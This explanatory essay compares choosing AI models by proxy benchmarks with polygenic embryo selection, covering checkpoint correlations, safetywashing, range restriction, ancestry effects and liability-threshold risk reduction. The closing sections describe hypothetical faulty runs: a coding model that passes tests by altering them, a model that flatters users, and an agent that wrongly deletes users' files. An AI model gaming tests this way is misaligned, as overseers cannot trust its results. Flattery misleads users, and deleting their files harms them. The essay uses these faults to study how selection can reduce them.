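*No Second Run* (2026) is a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a 30-billion-parameter model. The developers briefly fine-tuned 23 checkpoints and compared their scores before and after. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.80 among the 13 earlier checkpoints but only 0.44 among the ten later ones. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the score before fine-tuning fluctuated around 65 with no clear trend, while the score after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9. Longer pretraining was still helping, and a developer who looked only at the score before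 fine-tuning might have stopped too soon.

Training length is a simpler proxy than the base score and would have worked better. In a new calculation from the published scores, its rank correlation with the score after fine-tuning is 0.96 in both groups of checkpoints. Among the ten later checkpoints, training length orders 43 of the 45 pairs correctly, while the base score orders 30 of 44, leaving out one tie. The developers fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one seed and used different benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, so small differences mean little. But when scores follow a steady trend like this one, keeping the latest checkpoint is a strong baseline, as it was in the fine-tuning runs that Chang and colleagues studied.

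### Agents and reinforcement learning

The proxy is further from the target when the developer wants an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools. Base models usually can't operate the tools, so nearly all of them fail a realistic test. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) looked for a substitute test by comparing ten base models' scores on other benchmarks with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their released, post-trained versions. Two programming benchmarks differed greatly in how well they predicted the final result. The rank correlation was −0.39 for HumanEval, which asks for short programs, and 0.83 for a version of RepoBench, which asks the model to complete code that depends on other files.

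The paper's own method starts with a software fault that a strong agent has already fixed. It replays the agent's work and runs the project's tests after every change to the code to find the first change that makes them pass. The base model then receives everything before that change, and its score is the probability it gives to the change. Computed on faults from a separate benchmark, this score had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the final results. Asking the base model to pick the right change from four options gave 0.87, and letting it write the change itself gave 0.95.

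With only ten models, even a large correlation is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for RepoBench runs from about 0.4 to 0.96, and the HumanEval interval includes zero, so HumanEval may be uninformative rather than misleading. Different companies also post-trained the ten models. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the base models the same way, the resulting order matched their scores, which would happen by chance one time in six.

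The evidence is mixed for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reinforcing its successful attempts at tasks. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), checkpoints that could solve a larger share of problems at least once in several attempts generally also did better after reinforcement learning. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested whether base models could tell better answers from worse ones. The test scores put three models in the same order as their results after reinforcement learning on health questions, correctly placing a smaller model above a larger one. Three models are again too few to rule out luck.

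Scores taken between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can lose their value for selecting models. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to models that had been fine-tuned in different ways. The Qwen3 models ended with similar results whichever data they had been fine-tuned on, so selecting among them with even a perfect proxy would have gained little.

Predicting which problems a model will learn to solve is harder than predicting its average score. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), the best signal from the base model correlated with improvement on individual problems at only 0.36 for one model and 0.17 for another. These are R² values of 0.13 and 0.03, in the range of the weaker polygenic scores. Improvements in an earlier post-training run of the same base model predicted the new improvements better, because separate runs tend to fix the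 same problems.

### Which choices escape a low R²

A proxy is strong when the candidates differ a lot and the measurement is close to the target. Ranking varied datasets with small models meets both conditions on many benchmarks, and so does choosing between very different base models with a well-designed test. Similar datasets on a shortlist, repeated runs of a stable recipe and neighbouring checkpoints usually differ too little, so R² for these choices can be as low as it is for embryos.

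But a low R² matters less when the candidates are nearly equal. A developer who uses Zeng and colleagues' classifier loses little by choosing the wrong one of two variants that are almost equally good after fine-tuning. Parents risk more, because two brothers differ in height by about 5 cm on average, and parents using the 2019 score would pick the shorter one about a third of the time.

A proxy that points the wrong way is more harmful than a weak one. If a developer chose from ten of the variants by perplexity, with a correlation of −0.5, the expected result would be

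1.539 × (−0.5) ≈ −0.77 standard deviations

relative to the pool's average, so a random choice would be better. Perplexity was also least accurate for the pairs that differed most. More careful measurement of perplexity would only make the wrong choice more consistent.

Developers can guard against this by briefly fine-tuning a few finalists before they choose. In *No Second Run*, the developers fine-tuned each checkpoint with one or two passes over 6.3 billion tokens, about 0.05 percent of the number used in pretraining. Developers would also need to repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds when finalists are close, because the 0.53-point spread that Chen and colleagues found between fine-tuned models is larger than many gaps between neighbouring checkpoints.

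## Scores that lose accuracy within families and in new populations

The correlation between a proxy and its target can change from one group of candidates to another. Geneticists usually measure the accuracy of a polygenic score among unrelated adults of European descent, but parents use the score to choose among sibling embryos, and the family may have any ancestry. Similarly, much of the evidence that benchmarks predict each other comes from comparing models of very different sizes, but developers often choose among models of the same size.

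A polygenic score can predict less well among siblings because it partly measures family background, which siblings share. It can also predict less well in a new population because the same variants are less informative there. Benchmarks have a counterpart to each problem.

### What a comparison of siblings removes

In association studies of unrelated people, a genetic variant can appear to have effects it doesn't have. Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022) describe three causes in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*. People of different ancestry differ in which variants are common and in wealth and schooling, so a variant common in a rich region can appear to lengthen education. Parents also raise the children who inherit their genes. If a variant keeps parents in school longer, the home they provide may help their children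 do better, whether or not the children inherited the variant. Finally, tall people tend to marry tall people, so a child who inherits one height-increasing variant from the father is more likely to inherit others from the mother, and the estimated effect of the first variant then includes part of the effect of the others.

Siblings have the same parents, and chance decides which of the parents' variants each child inherits. We can write each child's trait as

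trait = family part + δ × score + other causes

where δ is the effect of the child's own score. The family part is the same for two siblings, so subtraction cancels it:

difference in trait = δ × difference in score + difference in other causes

The slope of a line fitted to the differences between many pairs of siblings is an estimate of δ. The slope of a line fitted to unrelated people, β, also includes any family influence correlated with the score. The ratio δ/β is the share of the score's effect that remains within families.

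In an invented example, each extra unit of a child's own score adds 0.2 points to a test result, and each extra unit in the parents' average score adds another 0.2 points through upbringing. The parents' average accounts for half the variance in children's scores, so β is 0.2 + 0.2/2 = 0.3. A one-unit difference in score therefore goes with an average difference of 0.3 points on the test between unrelated children, but only 0.2 between siblings. The surviving share is 67 percent, and parents who relied on β would overestimate their gain by 50 percent. This loss is in addition to the division by √2 in the gain formula, which accounts only for the smaller spread of siblings' scores.

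### How much of a cognitive score survives

The surviving share for Herasight's cognitive score was 88 percent among British siblings, with a 95 percent interval of about 78 to 97 percent. Two other statistical methods gave 84 and 85 percent.

A King's College London study of 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins from England and Wales found a much larger loss, as summarised in *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026). Non-identical twins are as closely related as other siblings but are the same age when tested. About 1,000 pairs had taken cognitive tests at a typical age. The table gives the difference in test results, in standard deviations, associated with a difference of one standard deviation in the polygenic score.

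| Group tested for cognitive ability | Effect among unrelated people (β) | Effect within families (δ) | Surviving share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins aged 7 to 10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60 |
| Twins aged 12 to 16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 52 |
| Twins aged about 25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 51 |
| Herasight, British adult siblings | 0.406 | 0.355 | 88 |
| Herasight, American siblings aged 9 and 10 | 0.380 | 0.363 | 96 |

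Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because rough 95 percent intervals for all three groups fall below 88 percent. The intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, are 40 to 80 percent for the youngest twins, 34 to 70 for the adolescents and 24 to 78 for the adults.

The choice of association data is also an unlikely explanation. Herasight left out studies of educational attainment because scores built from them lose much of their effect within families. But the twin researchers also predicted cognitive ability from a study of intelligence, not education. Herasight built a simpler score from the same study and reports that it also lost little of its effect among the British siblings.

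The people tested may matter more. The twin sample is representative of its birth cohort, whereas UK Biobank participants are volunteers, who tend to be better educated than average. If the volunteers' family circumstances vary less than the twins', family background adds less to β and the surviving share rises. The twin data offer some support for this explanation, because the average surviving share across cognitive and educational traits rose from 57 to 78 percent when the researchers controlled for the family's socioeconomic status. Herasight argues that selective volunteering also makes δ look too small, so the net effect on the surviving share is uncertain.

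Age doesn't obviously explain the gap, because the American children were about as old as the youngest twins and their scores lost almost no accuracy. But with only 736 pairs, the interval for the share of accuracy they kept runs from about 70 to 122 percent, which overlaps with the interval for the twins.

Other studies also give mixed evidence. Howe and colleagues combined data on about 178,000 siblings from 19 studies and found that the effects of variants associated with cognitive ability were 22 percent smaller within families (interval 6 to 37 percent). The remaining 78 percent lies between the other two estimates. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) used UK Biobank relatives and estimated a correlation of only 0.49 between variants' direct effects on cognitive ability and their effects in standard studies.

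That correlation of 0.49 is hard to reconcile with a small loss. For a score built from standard effects, the surviving share equals the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviation of direct effects to that of standard effects. For 88 percent to survive, that ratio would have to be 1.8. But Howe and colleagues found that common variants explained 14 percent of the variance in cognitive ability within families and 24 percent in the population. Those figures imply a ratio of about 0.76, and so a surviving share of about 37 percent (0.49 × √(0.14/0.24)). This calculation is new and rough, and Herasight's score might do better if its weights favour variants with direct effects.

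Herasight's 88 percent is therefore best treated as near the top of the plausible range. If the figure were instead 51 to 60 percent, as in the twins, the gain of 4.4 IQ points calculated earlier for the best of five embryos would fall to between 2.6 and 3.0. Lin argues that for most purposes it is legitimate to include differences between families, since they help to predict how people will do. Embryo selection is the exception, because all the embryos would grow up in the same family.

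### Height and disease

Height loses much less. Howe and colleagues put the loss at 10 percent (interval 8 to 12), which would reduce the earlier gain of 2.4 cm to about 2.2 cm. They found a loss of 47 percent for educational attainment, but most of the 25 traits they studied, including blood pressure, body mass index and cholesterol, showed little or no loss. They found no clear loss even for height in nearly 14,000 Chinese participants, so a loss measured in one country may not apply in another.

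Disease scores also seem to lose little accuracy within families. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* (Moore, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found no decrease in accuracy within families for 16 of 17 scores. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025) tested 40,872 siblings from 18,840 families and found similar accuracy within families for eight of nine diseases. *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for most of its 26 predictors.

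Both 2025 studies involve people from companies that sell embryo scores, but the results fit what Howe and colleagues found for clinical measurements. Small losses of accuracy would still be hard to detect, because a pair of siblings is informative only if one has the disease and the other doesn't. For a disease that affects 2 percent of people, 18,840 families would include roughly 700 such pairs. If an increase of one standard deviation in the score raised the odds of disease by 50 percent, the estimated effect would be uncertain by about 35 percent in either direction, so a 20 percent loss could go unnoticed.

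### Benchmarks that mostly measure scale

The amount of computation used to train an AI model plays a role similar to family background. Larger models trained on more text tend to do better at almost everything, so two benchmarks can be correlated across models even if each predicts the other poorly among models of the same scale.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capabilities score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most between models. This score captured 71 percent of the variance in the 12 benchmarks. They then computed the rank correlation of each safety benchmark with the capabilities score and, where they could estimate it, with training computation.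 In the table, a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups | 0.33 | 0.34 |
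| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Training computation predicted the models' ranking on TruthfulQA about as well as their results on the 12 other benchmarks did. A developer could therefore raise the TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety progress. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the individual correlations may differ for newer models.

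To see what might remain among models of equal computation, we can use the formula for a partial correlation, which removes the part of a correlation that a third quantity explains:

(r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²))

In the table, TruthfulQA has a correlation of 0.81 with the capabilities score and 0.83 with training computation. If capabilities and computation had a correlation of 0.9, the correlation between TruthfulQA and capabilities would fall from 0.81 to 0.26 among models trained with equal computation. If they had a correlation of 0.8, it would fall to 0.44. This new calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes the correlation between capabilities and computation and treats rank correlations as ordinary ones.

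Model size only partly explains why scores on different tasks are correlated. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed open models' results on 19 reasoning tasks and found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between tasks. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each task's score from the number of parameters. The average correlation between the residuals was 0.48. With the same conversions as for the proxies that Patel and colleagues tested, this lowers R² from 0.43 to 0.25 and decision accuracy from 73 to 67 percent. For models of the same size, one task would then predict another about as well as the 2019 height score predicts height.

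Even 0.48 may partly reflect scale, because models with the same number of parameters can train on very different amounts of text. Kearns also argues that the dominant common factor in earlier analyses of benchmarks was mostly a proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared. After Kearns put the scores on a logistic scale and adjusted for model size, the two largest factors explained 41 and 36 percent. But the logistic scale alone gave 41 and 37 percent, so it, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have split the dominant factor.

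Developers can keep differences in scale from inflating a benchmark's accuracy by checking it on models of equal size and training length. Magnusson and colleagues compared datasets this way, so scale did not inflate their 80 percent decision accuracy. Patel and colleagues tested their combined score on models of very different sizes, so scale may account for some of its accuracy.

Even models of equal scale differ from siblings, because developers choose their training recipes, while siblings inherit variants by chance. A team with good data, for example, may also have better training methods. Only runs that differ by seed have the random differences that make sibling comparisons informative.

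### A numerical example of range restriction

Even without any confounding, a correlation usually shrinks when candidates cover a narrower range of scores. Statisticians call this range restriction. To separate it from confounding, it helps to write the selection gain in terms of a slope, the number of target points that go with one extra benchmark point:

gain = e(n) × slope × standard deviation of the benchmark scores

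This is equivalent to the earlier formula, because the slope equals the correlation times the target's standard deviation, divided by the scores' standard deviation.

In a hypothetical market of models, differences in scale shift the benchmark and the target by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among models of the same scale, each also varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, and these variations have a correlation of only 0.2. Across the whole market, each has a variance of 10² + 5² = 125, and their covariance is 10² + 0.2 × 5² = 105. The correlation is therefore 105/125 = 0.84, which is also the slope when the target is regressed on the benchmark, because the two variances are equal.

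| Spread due to scale (points) | Correlation | Gain from the best of eight (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.4 |

A developer choosing among eight models of equal scale can expect to gain 1.4 points. Using the market-wide slope of 0.84 with the benchmark's smaller standard deviation of 5 would overestimate the gain at 6.0 points, more than four times as much. Range restriction alone would cut the gain from 13.4 to 6.0 points, and confounding by scale accounts for the remaining drop to 1.4.

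The gain for embryos shrinks in the same two steps. First, siblings' scores vary less (range restriction), which accounts for the division by √2. Second, the slope falls from β to δ because comparing siblings removes differences in family background. The second step may be small for Herasight's score, but it could be the larger one for many benchmarks.

### Accuracy falls with genetic distance

A score that works well among British siblings may work poorly in families of other ancestry. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) built scores for 84 traits from 371,018 white British people and applied them to 36,778 people in a Los Angeles biobank. They described each person's DNA by 20 coordinates that capture the main patterns of genetic variation in the British group, and defined genetic distance as the straight-line distance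 from the centre of that group.

They also estimated the score's accuracy for each person separately:

accuracy = 1 − (remaining variance in the person's genetic value / total genetic variance)

The genetic value is the combined effect of all of a person's variants on the trait. The remaining variance measures how uncertain that value is after the association study. In Los Angeles, the correlation between genetic distance and accuracy averaged −0.95 across the 84 traits. Among people of European ancestry, accuracy was 14 percent lower in the most distant tenth than in the nearest tenth. For height, the nearest tenth of Hispanic Latino participants had the same average accuracy as the most distant tenth of Europeans, so a broad ancestry label poorly predicts how accurate a score will be for one family.

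The −0.95 correlation is partly a result of the method, because the model behind the accuracy estimates predicts that uncertainty grows with distance. Ding and colleagues therefore also compared scores with measured height in 20 groups of participants, divided by distance. Accuracy again fell steadily, with a correlation of −0.92. Their accuracy estimates for individuals are upper limits, because they assume each variant has the same effect in everyone. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* found a correlation of −0.96 for a score for taking up smoking built from European data, but only −0.33 for one built from African data.

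Herasight tested its cognitive score on American children of several ancestries. Among 1,491 African American children, the effect was 66 percent as large as among European Americans, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. Because explained variance is proportional to the square of the effect, the score explained about 44 percent as much variance. The effect was 89 percent as large among Hispanic children and 59 percent as large among East Asian children, but the East Asian figure comes from only 136 children and has a standard error of 23 percentage points.

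These comparisons involve unrelated children, so they don't include the loss within families. If the two losses multiply, an African American couple could expect 0.88 × 0.66 = 58 percent of the effect that the score shows among unrelated Europeans. Replacing 0.88 with the 0.51 found among the adult twins lowers this to about 34 percent.

### Why genetic scores travel badly

Much of this loss occurs because most variants in a score are markers for causal variants nearby, and how reliably a marker and a causal variant occur together depends on a population's history. If their correlation is 0.9 in the population studied and 0.5 in another, the marker's correlation with the trait in the second population is 56 percent (0.5/0.9) of its value in the first, even if the causal variant has the same effect in both.

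Variants also differ in frequency between populations. A variant with frequency p and effect b contributes 2p(1 − p)b² to the variance of a trait. If its frequency is 1 percent in the study population and 30 percent in another, it contributes 21 times as much variance in the second, although the study had few carriers from whom to estimate its effect. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, calculated that differences in frequency and in the correlations between neighbouring variants explain 70 to 80 percent of the loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes.

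Omitting a single variant can even make a score predict the opposite of the real trend. A variant that strongly affects the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, is common in people of African ancestry but so rare in the British data that Ding and colleagues' score did not include it. In Los Angeles, people who were genetically more distant from the British sample had slightly fewer neutrophils on average but slightly higher predicted counts.

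One way to address this loss of accuracy is to give more weight to variants that are likely to be causal. Moore and colleagues did this using information about what different parts of the genome do. They report that their scores are more accurate across ancestries than earlier ones, especially in African and East Asian populations.

### Differences within one ancestry

Accuracy can also vary among people of the same ancestry. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (Mostafavi and Harpak, 2020) divided 337,536 unrelated white British people by sex, age or neighbourhood deprivation. It built scores from part of the sample and tested them on the rest, measuring accuracy as the extra variance the scores explained after accounting for characteristics such as age and sex.

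The score for body mass index explained 1.4 times as much variance in the youngest quarter of participants as in the oldest. The score for years of schooling explained twice as much in the most deprived quarter as in the least deprived, a difference comparable to the loss of accuracy between some ancestries. The blood pressure score explained 1.15 times as much in women as in men, although the association study included equal numbers of both. When the association study included only women, the ratio rose to 1.35.

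Differences in genetic ancestry cannot explain these gaps. Mostafavi and Harpak tested whether genetic influence is constant but people's environments vary more in some groups. Heritability would then fall in proportion as the trait's total variance rose, but it didn't follow that pattern. Genes may have different effects in different circumstances, and family background may contribute differently in each group. The researchers chose these three traits because earlier work suggested such differences, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

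Herasight looked for a related effect among about 5,000 American children and found no sign that the effect of its cognitive score varied with parental education, income or family conflict. This is reassuring for this score but doesn't rule out small differences.

### Models that match on one test and differ on another

For models, a new kind of task is the equivalent of a new population. Models trained with different seeds can score about the same on familiar data but very differently on unfamiliar data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, using a different seed each time. Accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent on new examples of the familiar kind. It ranged from 0 to 66 percent on sentences with subject and object swapped, where a model has to recognise that "the doctor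 visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

A range of 1.2 points among 100 runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, and much of that may be luck, as it was for Jordan's BERT base models. The familiar test therefore gives almost no basis for choosing among the runs. A short test of swapped sentences would easily separate the best runs from the worst.

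Lower scores on unfamiliar data harm selection only when they change the order of the candidates. If every candidate lost 20 points, the developer would still choose the best model. A developer therefore needs to know the correlation between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data, as well as the average drop.

More recent work suggests that language models developed after BERT have the same problem. Kearns cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems sharply altered models' scores. In Kearns's own data, the rank correlation between a reasoning task about sports and one about working out who is lying was only 0.11, even before the adjustment for size. The earlier results for the Paritok-4B checkpoints and HumanEval suggest that a benchmark can also be a poor guide to performance on realistic work.

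A laboratory can use DNA alone to measure a family's genetic distance from the population in which a score was developed, and can then estimate the loss of accuracy before any child is born. The losses observed in Herasight's data were close to those earlier work predicted. AI developers have no comparable theory to predict when a benchmark will stop working. They have no established measure of the distance between a mathematics benchmark and office work, for example, that they could use to estimate how closely performance on the two will correlate.

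Developers can measure the correlation between a benchmark and a trial on real work by testing the same models on both, but a small pool gives a poor estimate. If ten models show a correlation of 0.3, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.78. With 100 models, it would run from 0.11 to 0.47. A developer with only ten candidates learns more from the trial results, because they show which models do the work well.

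## Avoiding rare failures with a weak predictor

Selecting with a weak predictor raises the average of a trait only slightly, but it can make a rare bad outcome much less common. In theory, choosing the best of five embryos with a score that explains 8 percent of the variance in schizophrenia risk would roughly halve the chance of the disease. This happens because the tail of a normal distribution thins out so fast that a small shift in the average leaves far fewer cases beyond the threshold for the disease.

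### The liability-threshold model

Geneticists often treat a disease as the visible result of a continuous quantity called liability, which adds up all its genetic and non-genetic causes. They assume that liability is normally distributed and rescale it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person becomes ill if their liability exceeds a threshold t, which depends on the disease's prevalence. For example, t is 0.84 if 20 percent of people get the disease, 1.64 if 5 percent do, and 2.33 if 1 percent do. Nobody can measure liability directly, but the model fits the way many diseases run in families.

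Here, R² is the share of variance in liability that the polygenic score explains. Choosing the lowest-scoring of n embryos lowers the child's expected liability by e(n) × r / √2, just as choosing the highest-scoring embryo raises expected height.

Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, use IQ to show why a small shift matters. If doctors called an IQ below 70 a disorder, about a third of the people with it would have an IQ between 67.5 and 70. A gain of 2.5 points, the average from choosing among five embryos with the 2019 score, would lift them over the line.

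### Choosing the lowest risk or excluding the highest

Lencz and colleagues compared two ways of using a disease score. In high-risk exclusion, a couple discards any embryo that scores above a cut-off, such as the 98th percentile of the population, and picks at random from the rest. In lowest-risk prioritisation, the couple transfers the embryo with the lowest score. The table shows the relative reduction in risk with five embryos, followed by the absolute reduction in percentage points.

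| Rule and variance explained | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of five, R² = 5% | 43% (0.4) | 34% (1.7) | 25% (4.9) |
| Lowest of five, R² = 10% | 56% (0.6) | 47% (2.3) | 34% (6.8) |
| Lowest of five, R² = 30% | 81% (0.8) | 71% (3.6) | 56% (11.1) |
| Exclude top 2%, R² = 30% | 20% (0.2) | 9% (0.5) | 3% (0.6) |

The relative reductions in the last row are published figures. The other rows are new calculations from the same model and agree with the approximate values that Lencz and colleagues report. In 2021, predictors for most diseases reached an R² of at most about 10 percent, and no one expected more than 30 percent in the foreseeable future.

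With an R² of 10 percent or less, excluding embryos that score in the top 2 percent lowers risk by less than a tenth at every prevalence in the table, because few patients have scores that high. At a prevalence of 1 percent and an R² of 10 percent, only about one patient in ten would. A stricter cut-off lowers risk further until it excludes somewhere between the top quarter and the top half of scores. Beyond that, more couples have no embryo below the cut-off and have to choose at random.

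The number of embryos matters much more when choosing the lowest score than when excluding embryos above an extreme cut-off. For a disease with a prevalence of 5 percent and a score with an R² of 10 percent, choosing the lowest score gives a relative risk reduction of 26 percent with two embryos, 47 percent with five and 57 percent with ten. Extra embryos barely improve exclusion, because most couples have no embryo above the cut-off.

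A large relative reduction in risk can be a small absolute one. For schizophrenia, Lencz and colleagues calculated a relative reduction of 52 percent, but this raises the chance of avoiding the disease only from 99 to 99.5 percent. About 200 couples would have to select embryos to prevent one case. Type 2 diabetes is much more common, affecting more than 20 percent of Americans at some point in their lives. Selecting embryos with a score that captured everything common variants can predict about diabetes would lower the risk by 43 percent, or more than 8 percentage points, preventing one case for about every 12 couples.

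*What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021), a commentary on these results, reads them as evidence that screening has few benefits. It argues that parents who want to avoid disease would be uncomfortable choosing the "best" embryo, although that is the rule that works. This prediction about parents' attitudes doesn't contradict the calculated reductions.

### Smaller reductions in practice

Lencz and colleagues assumed that every embryo could be born. Klausner and colleagues show that replacing the number of embryos with the average number of possible births still overestimates the benefit of selection. A second possible birth reduces risk more than a third does, so couples with fewer possible births than average lose more than couples with more gain. The error is substantial when the average is below four or five.

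In one example, one parent has schizophrenia and the couple expects an average of four embryos, each with a 50 percent chance of being born. Selection lowers the child's risk from 7.95 to 6.43 percent, a relative reduction of 19 percent. This is much smaller than 52 percent because the couple has fewer possible births to choose from and because relative reductions shrink as the starting risk rises. But the absolute reduction of 1.5 percentage points is three times as large as for an average couple.

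Wang and colleagues studied breast cancer scores in real embryos and found that the differences were usually modest. They first tested the score on 184 women from families in which one sister had breast cancer and another did not. In a random pair of one affected and one unaffected woman, the affected woman had the higher score about 60 percent of the time. They then simulated choosing embryos by score instead of by appearance under the microscope. Among embryos without single-gene disorders, this lowered the chosen embryo's score by 12 percentiles on average. The difference fell to 10 percentiles when they also excluded embryos with abnormal chromosome numbers.

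In the women tested, each standard deviation of the score multiplied the odds of breast cancer by 1.40, so moving from the 50th to the 40th percentile would lower the odds by only about 8 percent. The difference is small partly because only 55 percent of cycles produced three or more transferable embryos. The embryos' scores were also more alike than the theory predicts, for reasons that are unclear. If half the variance lay between siblings, five embryos from randomly paired parents would span about 47 percentiles on average, but the median span in these cycles was about 25.

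### The same calculation for training runs

The model can also describe a fault that appears in a few training runs. The calculations for AI models in the rest of this section are new, and their inputs are invented. Suppose a run has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault, and a proxy explains 9 percent of the variance in the underlying liability, so the correlation is 0.3. A developer trains five independent runs and keeps the one with the lowest predicted liability. Its expected liability falls by

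1.163 × 0.3 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations

There is no division by √2 because the 9 percent describes differences between the runs themselves. Selection also narrows the spread of liability slightly, because the lowest of five scores varies less than a score picked at random. Its variance is 0.448 instead of 1, so the new standard deviation is

√(0.91 + 0.09 × 0.448) ≈ 0.975

The distance from the new mean to the threshold, in new standard deviations, is

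(2.326 + 0.349) / 0.975 ≈ 2.74

Only 0.3 percent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so a proxy that explains only 9 percent of the variance removes 70 percent of the failures. This is possible because about 63 percent of failing runs are within 0.35 standard deviations of the threshold.

| Rule | Chance that the chosen run has the fault |
|---|---|
| Pick a run at random | 1.0% |
| Discard runs in the worst 2% of proxy scores, then pick at random | 0.92% |
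| Discard the worst of the five, then pick at random | 0.72% |
| Keep the best of the five | 0.30% |

As with embryos, excluding only the worst-scoring candidate wastes most of the information in the scores. A developer who uses a weak safety score only to reject runs with alarming scores gets little protection from it.

The absolute reduction is 0.7 percentage points, so the developer would avoid about one failure per 140 releases. At four extra runs per release, avoiding each failure would take nearly 600 extra runs. That may be reasonable for a dangerous fault or a short fine-tuning run, but rarely for pretraining. If the five runs already exist, the developer gets the benefit with almost no extra work. Retraining until a run passes a test for the fault is a different procedure and has its own problems.

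### When the line is arbitrary

Gusev, who writes The Infinitesimal, objects that many of these reductions depend on where doctors set the threshold. Severe obesity, for example, is defined as a body mass index (BMI) above 40. In a simulation with ten embryos and a score with an R² of 9 percent, selection reduced the number of people above that threshold by nearly 45 percent. But in families with a BMI above 40, it lowered the children's average BMI only from 41 to 40. A person with a BMI just under 40 has nearly all the same health problems as one just over it. Cancer is different because a person either has a malignant tumour or doesn't, so moving someone below the threshold prevents the disease.

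Schizophrenia may lie somewhere between these cases. Gusev simulated it as a spectrum, with severe cases in the top 1 percent of liability, broader cases in the next 1 percent and mild ones down to the top 5 percent. The simulation then replaced each severe case with a selected sibling in the same environment. In families where the replacement was no longer a severe case, selection mainly made the illness milder. Most of these replacements were still in the top 5 percent, and about half of those were in the top 2 percent.

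Counting everyone in the population gives a more favourable result. With ten embryos and an R² of 8 percent, the liability-threshold model predicts that the share of people above the 1 percent line would fall to 0.4 percent, and the share above the 5 percent line to 2.4 percent. Every category shrinks because some severe cases become milder and some mild cases disappear. Gusev's simulation doesn't show this because it follows only people who would have been severely ill. The objection still holds for the size of the benefit to each person, which depends on how steeply harm rises with liability.

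Even cancer may not be a clear example. A later essay, quoted on the forum page *how embryo selection exploits our flawed intuitions about risk*, describes cancer as the result of damage that accumulates faster in some people than in others. On that view, a lower liability delays the disease but doesn't rule it out.

### Flattery and tampering

Flattery, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a matter of degree. Suppose the runs of one recipe give flattering answers to 10 percent of questions on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer calls any run above 14.7 percent a failure. Choosing the best of five with the same weak proxy cuts failures from 1 to 0.3 percent of releases, but the average rate of flattery falls only from 10 to 9.3 percent. A developer that would have released a run with a 15 percent rate might instead release one with a 14.3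 percent rate, which counts as a pass, but users would hardly notice the difference.

Suppose a coding model can learn during training to pass tests by altering them. If each run either picks up this habit or doesn't, and the habit is equally harmful whenever it appears, then 70 percent fewer faulty runs means 70 percent less harm.

Many faults are between these extremes. If an agent wrongly deletes a user's files in one task out of a million, the fault is all-or-nothing in each task, but its rate varies by degree across models. With millions of users, someone will eventually lose files, and selection can only make this less frequent. The table compares the benefit of choosing the best of five for different kinds of fault, using a proxy that explains 9 percent of the variance.

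| How harm depends on liability | Reduction in average harm |
|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line, as in the flattery example | 7% |
| Doubles with each standard deviation | 22% |
| Rises tenfold with each standard deviation | 61% |
| Appears only in the worst 1% of runs, and is equal in all of them | 70% |

A developer should therefore estimate how much harm a fault does at each level, rather than rely on the share of runs that cross a threshold the developer chose.

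### Faults the score cannot see

The liability-threshold model assumes that the score predicts liability as well in the tail as elsewhere. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* (Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assumption for 74 continuous traits in the UK Biobank. If the relation between score and trait is linear, people with extreme trait values should have correspondingly extreme scores on average. For 68 of the traits, scores in the top or bottom 1 percent of trait values did not fit this pattern, usually because they were closer to average than expected.

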